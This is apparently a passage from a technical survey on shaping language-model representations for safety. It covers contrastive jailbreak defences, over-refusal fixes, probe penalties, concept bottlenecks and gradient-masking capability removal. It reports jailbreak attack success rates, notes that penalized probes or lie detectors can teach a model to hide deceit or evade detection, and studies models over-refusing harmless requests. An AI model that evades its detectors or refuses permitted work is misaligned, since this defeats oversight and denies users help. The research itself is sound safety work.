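The text attack, REINFORCE-GCG, searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply, and its column uses the HarmBench judge. The embedding attack is stronger because it changes the input vectors directly. The two automatic judges, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, disagree greatly about the last defence. Simko and colleagues attribute this to HarmBench's tendency to count an answer as harmful because of its first words, even if the rest is nonsense. StrongREJECT's figures are more informative about whether an attacker gets usable instructions. However, they cover only 41 harmful behaviours, so 4.9% is two successes.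 The triplet defence also beat circuit breaking on Mistral, but attacks succeeded more often than on Llama.

It is less clear that pulling safe and harmful text apart helped. Removing the term that pushes harmless representations away from c weakened the defence against text attacks and strengthened it against embedding attacks, with little difference overall. The defence still beat both circuit breaking and RepBend. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from gathering the harmful representations together and using a margin.

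### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Work on over-refusal, where an aligned model rejects harmless requests such as the Python question, makes a stronger case for explicitly comparing harmful with harmless text. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trace over-refusal to how training on one prompt affects the model's response to another. When a model learns to refuse prompt x, its probability of refusing prompt x′ rises roughly in proportion to K(x′, x), which measures how similarly the outputs for the two prompts depend on the model's parameters. In the model they measured, K was high between toxic prompts and harmless prompts that only look toxic, and ordinary safety training hardly changed it.

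Their remedy, DCR, is a short contrastive stage before safety training. They prove that, if the later layers are frozen and the network responds almost linearly to small changes, K is at most about

c · h(x′)ᵀ Q h(x)

where h is the activation at the layer in question, c is a constant and Q weights the directions that matter. Pushing the activations of toxic and toxic-looking prompts apart in those directions therefore limits how far refusal can spread from one to the other.

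The experiments used pretrained versions of Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3-8B, without safety training. The contrastive stage used 500 toxic and 250 toxic-looking prompts and changed only the layers up to the middle of the network. Standard fine-tuning followed, with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless but alarming requests, LLaMA complied 85% of the time, compared with 59% without the contrastive stage, while its safety score fell from 93% to 91%. Adding the same toxic-looking prompts to the fine-tuning data instead left compliance at 59%. The larger Qwen model complied 71% of the time with the contrastive stage, 34% without it, and 53% when the prompts were added to the fine-tuning data instead.

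This is the most direct evidence that contrastive shaping before alignment training can make that training more precise. The separation also lasted through the fine-tuning that followed, since the smallest model refused more toxic prompts while its compliance with prompts that only looked toxic stayed high. But the shaping lowered LLaMA's accuracy from 56% to 51% on a set of hard science questions and from 45% to 39% on another question set.

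A method from October 2026 intervenes later. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the finished chat models Gemma-7B-it, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat. They had noticed that harmful requests and wrongly refused ones look distinct at layer 13 of the smaller Llama but increasingly overlap in deeper layers. Their method, GOAL, applies a contrastive loss at the last layer to keep the two apart. It also finds the few directions in parameter space that contain most of the gradient from harmful examples, and removes those directions from the gradients of the harmless look-alikes:

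g ← g − Pg

where P projects onto the harmful-gradient directions. Training on a harmless request then no longer moves the parameters along the directions that refusal training uses.

With 500 training examples, GOAL raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance on the hard part of OR-Bench from 26% to 77%, compared with 66% for ordinary fine-tuning. The model's score on one of two safety tests stayed at 96%. Across the three models, the contrastive loss alone improved this OR-Bench compliance over ordinary fine-tuning by 3 to 7 percentage points, the gradient projection alone by 6 to 11, and both together by 11 to 14. The researchers' explanation is that a contrastive loss changes where representations lie but does not directly control the gradients that push a model toward refusal.

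They also retrained DCR on their chat models. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 3 to 7 points on the same test, and it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in two of the three models on XSTest, another over-refusal test. The two studies used different models, data and judges, so comparing them doesn't establish whether DCR works better before alignment training than after it.

### The gap in pretraining

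Of these interventions, DCR starts earliest in training, but still after pretraining. Circuit breaking, the triplet defence and GOAL all start from chat models, as does the defence in *Bleeding Pathways* (2025), which separates the hidden states of harmful and harmless answers. No known published experiment has used a contrastive loss with safety labels during pretraining or midtraining, so this part of the proposal is untested.

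Earlier work has used contrastive losses and safety labels separately. *COCO-LM* (2021) added a contrastive loss to language-model pretraining. It used two altered versions of the same passage as the positive pair and had no safety labels. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) used toxicity labels while continuing the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model, but the labels changed the loss on individual tokens, not the distances between representations. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) kept the ordinary prediction loss and changed the training text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) used probes to measure how well safe and unsafe text were separated, but it also intervened by rewriting the training text.

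A contrastive loss would have to be adapted for use in pretraining. The defences compare each representation with its position in a finished model, which doesn't exist early in pretraining. The labels would also apply to whole documents, which may contain a single harmful paragraph among harmless ones.

### Class collapse

A supervised contrastive loss is lowest when every example in a class has the same representation and the classes are as far apart as possible. With two classes, the representations form two points at opposite poles of a sphere. Researchers use the term "class collapse" for this disappearance of differences within a class.

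Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, proved that a collapsed representation makes it nearly impossible to learn distinctions within a class later. They trained an image network with only the labels "animal" and "vehicle", froze it, and fitted a linear probe to recognise the ten original categories, such as cats and trucks. The probe was right 51.8% of the time, compared with 77.6% for a network trained by InfoNCE without any labels. With 20 broad labels and 100 finer categories, the gap was much smaller, 56.1% against 60.5%. The researchers note that collapse is easier with fewer classes, which is a concern for a scheme with only two.

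Collapse does not always do this much damage. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on 100 image classes and tested it on 11 other datasets. Average accuracy was 68.0% with the purely supervised loss, 69.1% with an equal mix of supervised and label-free losses, and 63.1% with the label-free loss alone. The damage is greatest when a later task depends on distinctions within one of the trained classes.

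Alignment training depends on such distinctions. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller may come from someone in despair, a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets, or a nursing student. A good assistant would answer each differently. If all three questions are in one "harmful" cluster, the later layers have little information to distinguish them beyond what attention can recover from other tokens. By Lu and colleagues' argument, teaching the model to refuse one would also make it refuse the others.

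The same spread of refusal helps against jailbreaks, because refusal learned on a few harmful requests carries over to the rest. Simko and colleagues deliberately gather harmful representations together to encourage uniform refusals or warnings instead of detailed answers. This is reasonable for a final safeguard, but it would be a poor starting point for a model that still has to learn when a dangerous subject calls for help rather than refusal.

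During pretraining, the prediction loss would counteract complete collapse, where all harmful texts get the same representation. A bomb manual and a racist tirade continue with different words, so a model that represented them identically would predict both badly. Nobody has measured how strong this effect would be relative to a contrastive penalty.

Adding a label-free term is a cheap further protection. Suppose the total contrastive loss is (1 − α)L_supervised + αL_label-free. For two large classes, the exact condition that Lee, Oh and colleagues derive for avoiding complete collapse reduces to

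α > 2 / (1 + e^(2/τ))

At τ = 0.5, the label-free term needs only about 4% of the weight. The theorem assumes that training can place representations freely, which isn't possible in a language model.

Variation within a class also has to be meaningful. Chen, Fu and colleagues show that if a network is flexible enough, swapping the positions of a class's members doesn't change the loss, so a spread-out class may still be badly organized. To address this, they used altered copies of each image as positive pairs and added a small autoencoder. Together with a spreading term, these changes raised accuracy in the animal-and-vehicle test to 79.1%. Text is harder to alter safely because changing one word can make a harmless request harmful.

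A developer could instead use finer labels. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) first trains a separate detector on the labels "harmful" and "benign", then tests a refinement stage for subclusters of harmful prompts. It leaves the language model unchanged. The equivalent for a language model would be to separate self-harm, weapons and fraud from one another, and to distinguish requests for instructions from discussion of the same subject, before alignment training teaches the model how to treat each.

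## Probes and labelled concepts in the training loss

Instead of using labels to compare texts with one another, a developer can attach a linear probe to the network during training and add the probe's error to the prediction loss:

L = L_LM + λ L_probe

Here L_LM is the prediction loss. For an activation h, the probe computes the probability that the concept is present as p = σ(w · h + b). The vector w is the probe's direction, and σ is now the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probe's loss is −log p when the concept is labelled present (y = 1) and −log(1 − p) when it is labelled absent (y = 0).

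A positive λ rewards the network for making the concept easy to read, and a negative λ penalizes it for doing so. The gradient of the probe loss with respect to h is (p − y)w, so training pushes h along the probe's direction w, whichever sign λ has. For example, if the probe gives a deceitful passage a 0.6 probability of being deceitful, training with λ = 1 pushes h forward along w with a strength of 0.4, and training with λ = −1 pushes it back equally hard.

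Whether the loss should reward or penalize making a concept readable depends on the concept. An assistant has to recognise deceit and danger to respond well to them, so a developer would normally want those concepts to be readable. A penalty suits information that should not affect an answer, such as the user's race. Critics of anchoring had in mind a penalty on a deceit probe, which may train the model to hide the deceit instead of removing it.

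### Gradient reversal

A developer who penalizes a concept usually trains the probe at the same time, so the probe's weights should lower L_probe while the network's weights raise it. Gradient reversal does both in one pass:

1. The network computes h and passes it unchanged to the probe and to the main task.
2. The probe predicts the label, which gives L_probe.
3. Working backward from that loss, training adjusts w and b in the usual direction, so the probe improves.
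4. Where the gradient crosses from the probe into the network, the program multiplies it by −λ (with λ positive here). The network's weights therefore change in the direction that makes the probe worse.
5. The network adds this reversed gradient to the gradient from its main task.

With a fixed probe, steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 remain, and training only has to change the representation along one direction. If the concept is present in two coordinates and the probe reads the first, training can clear the first and leave the second alone. The penalty also has no stopping point. The reversed push is only 0.01 when the probe is 99% sure and right, but it grows to 0.5 when the probe is undecided and approaches 1 as the probe becomes confidently wrong. Training can therefore make the probe wrong every time, which doesn't remove the concept, since anyone can recover it by flipping the probe's answers.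 Rewarding a fixed probe avoids this problem and is close to anchoring, because the developer has chosen the direction.

A jointly trained probe can learn to read the concept from the second coordinate, and it can flip its answers back. If half the examples have the concept, its accuracy should settle near 50%. But the probe starts each update from its current weights and has only a few steps to adapt before the network changes again. An accuracy of 50% can therefore mean that the concept is gone or that this probe can no longer detect it. Periodic retraining addresses this by restarting the probe from random weights, ideally giving it time to learn before its gradient affects the network again.

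### What penalized networks still encode

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how much information a penalty removes when it appears to have worked. They trained small recurrent networks on tweets, either to predict sentiment or to tell whether the tweet had mentioned another user. They used gradient reversal to try to remove information about the writer's race (estimated from location and wording), gender or age. Random guessing would be right half the time on every label.

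During training, the adversarial probe's accuracy fell to about 50%, as intended. The researchers then froze the network and trained a new classifier on its representations, with the same architecture and the same examples as the adversary. It recovered the attribute in every case:

| Main task and attribute | Recovered without a penalty | Recovered with a penalty | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
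| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

Measured as accuracy above chance, the penalty removed 59% of the information about race in the sentiment task but only 16% of the information about gender. The new classifier did slightly better on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, recovering race from the sentiment network 59.7% of the time. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed all of the information. Restarting the adversary every few epochs did not help further, and penalty weights above 5 made the main task too unstable to learn.

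In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found that a probe may rely on features that merely accompany the concept. They proved that this can happen even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. If most of the deceitful passages in a dataset concern money, for example, the probe's direction will be partly a money direction. Penalizing it would make the model worse at finance and leave some of the deceit in place. They also showed that, in the worst case, removing a concept with a probe destroys everything the main task needs. Rewards have a similar problem, because a positive λ would strengthen the same mixture of deceit and money and so could increase entanglement.

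If the average activation is the same with and without a concept, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. The probe's loss is convex in its score, so its average loss within each class is at least the loss from giving every member the class's average score. When the average activations are equal, both classes have the same average score, so the probe does no better than giving every example that score. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used this condition in *LEACE* to erase all linearly readable information about a concept with the smallest possible change to the activations. A nonlinear probe may still recover the concept. For example, if a coordinate is +1 or −1 equally often when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, the averages are equal, but squaring the coordinate recovers the concept perfectly.

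These results come mostly from small classifiers or from edits to finished models. For deception detectors, Cundy and Gleave (2025) report in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that training against a detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. It is therefore hard to trust that a penalty worked based only on the probe that supplied it, and a developer needs at least a fresh, stronger probe to check the result.

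### Concept bottlenecks and whitening

Rewarding a probe avoids the hiding problem, but the model can still ignore the readable copy. Concept bottleneck models, which date from 2020, prevent this by forcing the prediction to pass through the concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the network first maps an input x to scores c = φ(x), one for each named concept, and a second function then predicts the answer y = ψ(c) from the scores alone. One loss compares the scores with human labels, and another compares the predicted answer with the correct one. If ψ is linear, the answer is a weighted sum of concepts, and a reader can see how much each contributed.

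However, no list of concepts covers everything a text generator needs. A generative version from 2024 adds a channel of unnamed features u alongside the named concepts c, and an orthogonality loss that pushes the unnamed features toward right angles with the named ones. Without this loss, the model could learn a second copy of a named concept in u and use it instead of the one in c.

Concept whitening aligns a layer's axes with concepts but does not restrict the layer to them. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, transform each activation as

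z = Qᵀ W (h − μ)

Subtracting the mean μ centres the activations. The matrix W then rescales and mixes them so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. Q rotates the result so that examples of the first concept strongly activate the first axis, examples of the second activate the second, and so on. This rotation keeps the coordinates uncorrelated.

Related concepts still conflict under whitening, as they do when a developer anchors them at right angles. Suppose deceit and manipulation have a correlation of 0.8 in the training text. In the best symmetric pair of uncorrelated axes, each axis then correlates at (√1.8 + √0.2)/2, or 0.89, with its own concept and at 0.45 with the other. Whitening also allows no more axes than the layer has dimensions, which is too few for the tens of thousands of concepts in a text corpus.

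### Pretraining with 33,732 labelled concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has taken the bottleneck approach furthest in language models. It first needed labels for a pretraining corpus. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) describes how the company split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and had a 24-billion-parameter language model tag each one with its topics, purpose and tone. This produced nearly 500 million tags, about 14 million of them distinct. A clustering algorithm sorted the distinct tags into 80,000 groups, and the team discarded 17,443 groups whose members did not belong together. Naming the rest and merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts, such as "Orbital mechanics" and "Planetary moons". The finished system labelled 1.5 trillion tokens.

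Human raters and language models rated the labels from 1 to 5. About 97% of the passage-concept pairs passed, but a pass required only a 2, meaning the concept is at least minimally present. The labels are therefore broad and somewhat noisy, as the company intended for the fine-grained tags.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model of eight billion parameters that the company had pretrained with these labels. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and can work on several at once. Between the last transformer layer and the scoring of the vocabulary sits a concept module, which splits the activation into three parts:

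h = Σₖ aₖeₖ + Σⱼ bⱼuⱼ + r

The first sum covers the roughly 33,000 named concepts, where eₖ is the vector for concept k and aₖ is its strength. The second covers about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without labels, and r is the remainder. A token's score is the dot product of h with that token's vector, so it is exactly the sum of one contribution from each concept and one from r. If concept k contributes 3 to a token's score, setting aₖ to zero divides the token's odds by e³, about 20, relative to a token that the concept does not affect.

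The module accounts for 4% of the model's parameters, according to Madsen and colleagues, and appears to reduce performance only slightly. They trained models with and without it across a thousandfold range of compute, and found a small gap in performance that stayed constant with scale. The named concepts also became easier to detect and better separated from the unnamed ones as compute increased. The full model, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, scored within about 10% of the average of similarly sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The paired experiments are better evidence of the module's effect, because the open models also differ in data and design.

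All of these measurements come from Guide Labs. An outside commenter, in a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that a loss which aligns activations with labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Taken literally, the objection is wrong for this architecture, because every named concept feeds directly into the token scores. But the loss does not guarantee that a concept's effect matches its name. Each strength aₖ can take many values, so training can use small differences in it to encode something other than the label.

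Guide Labs reports that the concept module supplies over 84% of the contribution to token predictions, and that removing r has only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both results combine the named concepts with the 100,000 discovered ones, so they don't show how much of the prediction passes through human-labelled concepts. Removing the discovered concepts as well as r would show this. The company also reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts, meaning that a passage with the concept outranks one without it 96.2% of the time. Even with such good ranking, there can be many errors because there are so many concepts. For example, a 1% false-positive rate would attach about 337 wrong concepts to a passage that contains a dozen.

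The module is limited in what it can reveal about reasoning because it comes after all the transformer layers, which work with ordinary, unlabelled activations. Its concepts describe what the model is about to write, not necessarily how it decided to write it. They also describe mainly topic and tone, whereas deceit is a mismatch between what a model represents as true and what it writes. The label for fraud would apply to an honest essay on the subject but not to a lie about Jupiter's moons, which would be labelled as astronomy.

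Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using the concepts in place of some alignment training. When the model produces something harmful, such as instructions for an explosive device, the developer identifies the concepts behind the output and suppresses them at inference. This is fast and doesn't change the weights, but it could also impair answers to legitimate questions that depend on the same concepts, such as a mining engineer's. Nor does it test whether labelled concepts make alignment training more precise, which would require comparing the model with an otherwise identical one that lacks the concept module.

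### One bit for safety

*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reduces the labelled concepts to a single bit, s, which is 1 for a safe request and 0 for an unsafe one. It inserts this bit halfway through the layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already gone through alignment training. Although the method repairs a finished model, it shows how a concept can be readable and controllable but still wrong.

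Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers froze the original model and trained a new module to classify 36,000 requests, half of them safe. The module processes the whole request at once and sets s to 1 if its score is above zero. In the second stage, they paired each of 9,000 ordinary requests with a helpful answer and with a refusal. They set s to 1 for the helpful answer and 0 for the refusal, then trained the upper layers to produce the matching answer. Since the request was the same both times, only s indicated which answer was correct.

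They then used XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests that resemble harmful ones and 200 unsafe requests:

| | Safe requests answered | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Original model fine-tuned on the helpful answers | 84.8% | 55.0% |
| Researchers set the bit to "safe" | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Researchers set the bit to "unsafe" | 0% | 100% |
| Model sets the bit from the last token of the request | 32.8% | 99.5% |
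| Model sets the bit from the average over all tokens | 32.4% | 99.5% |

Setting the bit to "unsafe" made the model refuse everything, so the bit controls refusal almost completely in that direction. When the model set the bit itself, it refused about 155 more of the 250 safe requests than the original model had, including the question about killing a Python process. The classifier had separated safe from unsafe requests almost perfectly on held-out data from its own training sources. But all the safe examples in those sources were ordinary instructions, so it could succeed by detecting alarming subjects and words, without learning what makes a request harmful.

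With the safety bit set to "safe", the model still refused 39% of the unsafe requests, nearly as many as the original model. The older safety training therefore still affects the output without passing through the bit. The module also has unsupervised bits meant to preserve the request's content, but the researchers fill them at random both in the second stage and in use. Random bits can't carry content, so the request must reach the upper layers by another route, and the original model's judgement of it can bypass the safety bit the same way.

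Across three collections of harmful requests and four styles of prompt, the average attack success rate fell from 24.1% to about 2.2%. A model that refuses most alarming but harmless requests would probably do well on this measure. The exception was an attack that appends extra text to the requests in one collection. It succeeded 18.6% to 20.4% of the time, compared with 5.8% against the model fine-tuned on helpful answers alone. The new module also lowered accuracy on a school-level maths test from 36.1% to 24.0%, even with the bit set to "safe". Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of maths in their training data and partly to the bottleneck.

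### Testing whether the model uses a concept

In a linear network, a probe can read a concept that the later layers don't use. Suppose the probe reads w · h, while the later layers base their answer on v · h, where v is some other direction. Adding δw to h changes v · h by δ(v · w), which is zero if v and w are at right angles, however accurate the probe is. Training with a probe loss improves w · h as a readout, but the probe loss itself does not turn v toward w.

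Steering is therefore a better test than a probe's accuracy of whether a model uses a concept, but the output should change in the specific way the concept's name predicts, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran a good test of this kind in *AlignSAE*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people, froze it, and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, which here had 100,000 free features and six reserved ones for birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Extra losses tied each kind of question to its reserved feature and discouraged the free features from duplicating it.

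For the swap test, the researchers asked the model for one fact about a person, such as their university, and added the vector for a different kind of fact, such as birth city. The swap succeeded only if the model answered with that person's correct birth city. At the sixth layer, 85% of swaps succeeded, although each reserved feature matched its kind of question perfectly. At the input end of the network, the information for each kind of question was spread across several reserved features.

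Successfully swapping a concept by adding a vector shows that the concept can change the output, but the model may normally rely on something else. Deleting the concept tests whether the model needs it, but a model with two copies may perform normally after losing either one, which could make the concept look unnecessary when it isn't. A convincing test would add and delete the concept on new kinds of text, at strengths that occur naturally, and compare the effect with that of an unrelated direction of the same size. It would also train a new probe after each deletion to look for surviving copies.

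Developers can build use into training as well as test for it. The second stage of the Safe Transformer does this by setting the bit by hand and training the output to follow. Another option is to put the labels on the output itself, where the model cannot ignore them. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Concept Training for Human-Aligned Language Models*, reward a model for predicting any word that fits the intended meaning. After "this website is safe to", they accept "browse", "search", "visit" and similar words, and use the loss

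L = (1 − λ) L_LM + λ (−log Σₜ p(t))

where the sum runs over the acceptable words. If "browse" has a probability of 0.2 and the other acceptable words have 0.2 between them, the ordinary loss is 1.61 and the concept loss is 0.92.

Zhang and colleagues continued training pretrained Llama models of one to eight billion parameters on 2,000 short texts. Words with different meanings moved further apart in the last layer, while interchangeable words stayed about as close, so the loss on outputs had also reshaped the representations. At moderate values of λ, the models predicted nouns, verbs and adjectives better and text as a whole slightly worse. The separation improved less in the largest model, which the researchers think already distinguished meanings well. Their concepts are sets of near-synonyms. Applying the same idea to deceit would be harder because an honest sentence and a deceitful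 one can use identical words.

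## Confining a capability to chosen parameters

Labels can also determine which parameters an example updates. Text labeled as virology, for instance, might update only a small part of the network, which the developer can later delete.

A developer could instead filter the virology text out before training, but the model would still learn from whatever the filter missed. The developer would also have to pretrain twice to offer one version to the public and another to a vetted laboratory.

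### Gradient routing

Backpropagation calculates gradients by starting at the loss and working backward through the network, one connection at a time. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, give each connection a weight α that depends on the training example:

D(v) = Σᵤ α(v→u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v

Here D(v) is the routed gradient at activation v, and the sum runs over the activations u that v feeds into. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, and setting an α to 0 blocks the learning signal along that connection. The model still uses the whole network to make its predictions.

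In their simplest test, the researchers trained an autoencoder to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, with a penalty on large values. Training on digits 0 to 4 could update only the first half of this code, and training on digits 5 to 9 only the second half. A separate decoder, trained on the second half alone, redrew 5 to 9 well but gave nearly the same output for every digit from 0 to 4. Ordinary training does not produce this split, because the code an autoencoder learns from one set of digits is normally enough to redraw the other set.

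They also trained a 303-million-parameter language model in which all learning from predictions of the token "California" had to pass through the first dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, although they had routed only "California". Adding a single number to that dimension made the model write about California. Like anchoring, this method puts a concept on a chosen axis, but without adding a term for angles to the loss.

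To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to some layers, route the unwanted text to those neurons during training, and then delete the neurons. A few steps of training on ordinary text repair the damage. They tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, the method removed more of the capability than filtering did. With half of them labelled, it raised the loss on forest stories by about 0.5, versus about 0.3 for filtering, according to the forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*. However, the loss on other stories also rose, in proportion to the amount of text routed.

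The damage was greater in a model of 0.7 billion parameters, where they routed 20 tokens such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The effect became selective only after a short repair, followed by brief retraining on two virology documents. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation barely changed the virology figure, so the deletion had affected more than those words.

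### Selective Gradient Masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In every layer, they reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons for the forget set, the data containing the knowledge they want to remove from the model. In their largest model, they reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons per layer. The remaining parameters, normally including the vectors for the tokens, are for the retain set, the data on which the model should still perform well.

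A classifier divides the training text into examples that clearly belong to the forget set, those that clearly belong to the retain set, and unlabelled ones that may belong to either.

| Training text | Prediction (forward pass) | Learning (backward pass) | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | Whole network | Gradients of ordinary parameters set to zero | Reserved only |
| Retain | Reserved parameters set to zero | Normal | Ordinary only |
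| Unlabelled | Whole network | Normal | All |

The rule for retain examples trains the ordinary parameters to work without the reserved ones. At the end of training, the developer ablates the reserved parameters by permanently setting them to zero.

SGTM masks the gradients of parameters, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations. The MLP formula makes the difference clear: each neuron adds mᵢvᵢ to the output, with mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ). If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP's output, the neuron's gradients are:

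- for the value vector vᵢ, mᵢδ
- for the activation mᵢ, vᵢ · δ
- for the key kᵢ, (vᵢ · δ) σ′(x · kᵢ) x
- for the input x, which earlier layers produced, (vᵢ · δ) σ′(x · kᵢ) kᵢ

Masking the activation's gradient replaces vᵢ · δ with zero. Forget text then no longer updates the key, as intended, but it still updates the value vector, whose gradient does not contain vᵢ · δ. The neuron also stops passing a gradient back to earlier layers, so the reserved parameters there receive an incomplete gradient. If a developer masks all but 64 of 4,096 neurons, less than 2% of them pass a gradient back through the MLP.

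On labelled forget text, SGTM calculates all the gradients correctly and then discards those of the ordinary parameters. The reserved parameters therefore receive their true gradients, and the ordinary value vectors are not updated. This made a large difference in practice. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the original method ended with losses that a filtered model had reached about 20% of the way through its training.

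### How unlabelled examples reach the reserved parameters

Both teams found that much of what the model learns from unlabelled forget examples still ends up in the reserved parameters, even though the training rule lets these examples update the whole network. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They suggest that labelled examples first create useful features in the reserved parameters, and that these features then help predict similar unlabelled text, which reduces the error on that text and leaves less for the other parameters to learn.

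For example, suppose the ordinary parameters alone would give the correct next word a probability of 0.1. The gradient on that word's score then has size 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the reserved neurons raise the probability to 0.8, the gradient shrinks to 0.2, so the ordinary parameters receive a much weaker signal to learn the same thing.

This explanation holds only if the reserved region helps predict unlabelled text. In the forest experiment, Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design that gives each kind of text its own expert network and uses only one expert per layer at a time. Unlabelled forest stories went to the expert for ordinary stories, so the forest expert could not help predict them. Deleting the forest expert removed forest knowledge only when every forest story had a label.

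Shilov and colleagues tested for absorption by measuring gradients. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They then turned off all masking, ran new stories through the model and measured the relative gradient norm, |∇θ|/|θ|, which is the size of the proposed update divided by the size of the parameters. Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved parameters than in the ordinary ones, and English stories did the reverse. Relative gradients in the reserved parameters were also much larger for Spanish than for English.

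The ordinary parameters, however, received updates of similar size from both languages. If update size alone determined what they learned, they should have learned a good deal of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, but they did not measure it. They had trained this model with perfect labels, so the result shows where updates from unlabelled text would go once the separation exists, but not how the separation forms when labels are missing from the start.

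### Measuring leakage

The same bilingual models provide a more direct measure of how much escapes. Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, which told them how much Spanish text corresponds to a given loss on Spanish. They define leakage as

leakage = Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens

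In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. A model trained on filtered data would have 100% leakage by definition, because it learns normally from everything the filter misses.

Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% in this model when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and it was consistently lower in larger models, which ranged from 8 to 64 million parameters. These results are encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny, and Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because so many of its words are different. The figures may also be somewhat low, because ablation can push the probability of certain words close to zero and so inflate the loss. The researchers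 corrected for this elsewhere in the paper but not when they calculated leakage.

Absorption also made the model worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the SGTM model's loss on English was about the same as the filtered model's loss 80% of the way through training.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Missing labels are a practical problem. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but 56% of the text it flags is harmless. In their most realistic experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and used Wikipedia's own topic classifier for labels. Articles whose top category was biology, 3.7% of the text, formed the forget set. They treated 10% of the remaining articles as retain examples and left the rest unlabelled, because an article on medicine or chemistry may contain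 a lot of biology.

They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Because a difference in loss is hard to interpret, they converted each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less compute.

| Compute penalty | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth science | General knowledge |
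|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The filtered models have negative penalties because they were trained with the same total compute on a smaller dataset, so more of their training was on general articles.

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge. Measured in compute, about 1% remained, compared with 5% after weak filtering. SGTM also removed much more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than weak filtering did. Shilov and colleagues prefer to compare the methods at equal performance on other subjects, and in that comparison SGTM always had the higher biology loss. The pattern was similar when they removed military history and warfare instead. But they acknowledge that filtering could have been good enough in this setting.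 Their argument for SGTM depends on larger models being able to learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that a filter misses.

In principle, one SGTM run produces two models, a full version for trusted users and an ablated one for everyone else. But the settings that removed the most biology from the ablated version also left the full version poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%, presumably because so few parameters could learn from the labelled articles. Enlarging the reserved region and letting biology text update some shared parameters reduced that penalty to 30%, but also reduced the ablated version's biology penalty from 99% to 88%.

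### Several removable modules in one model

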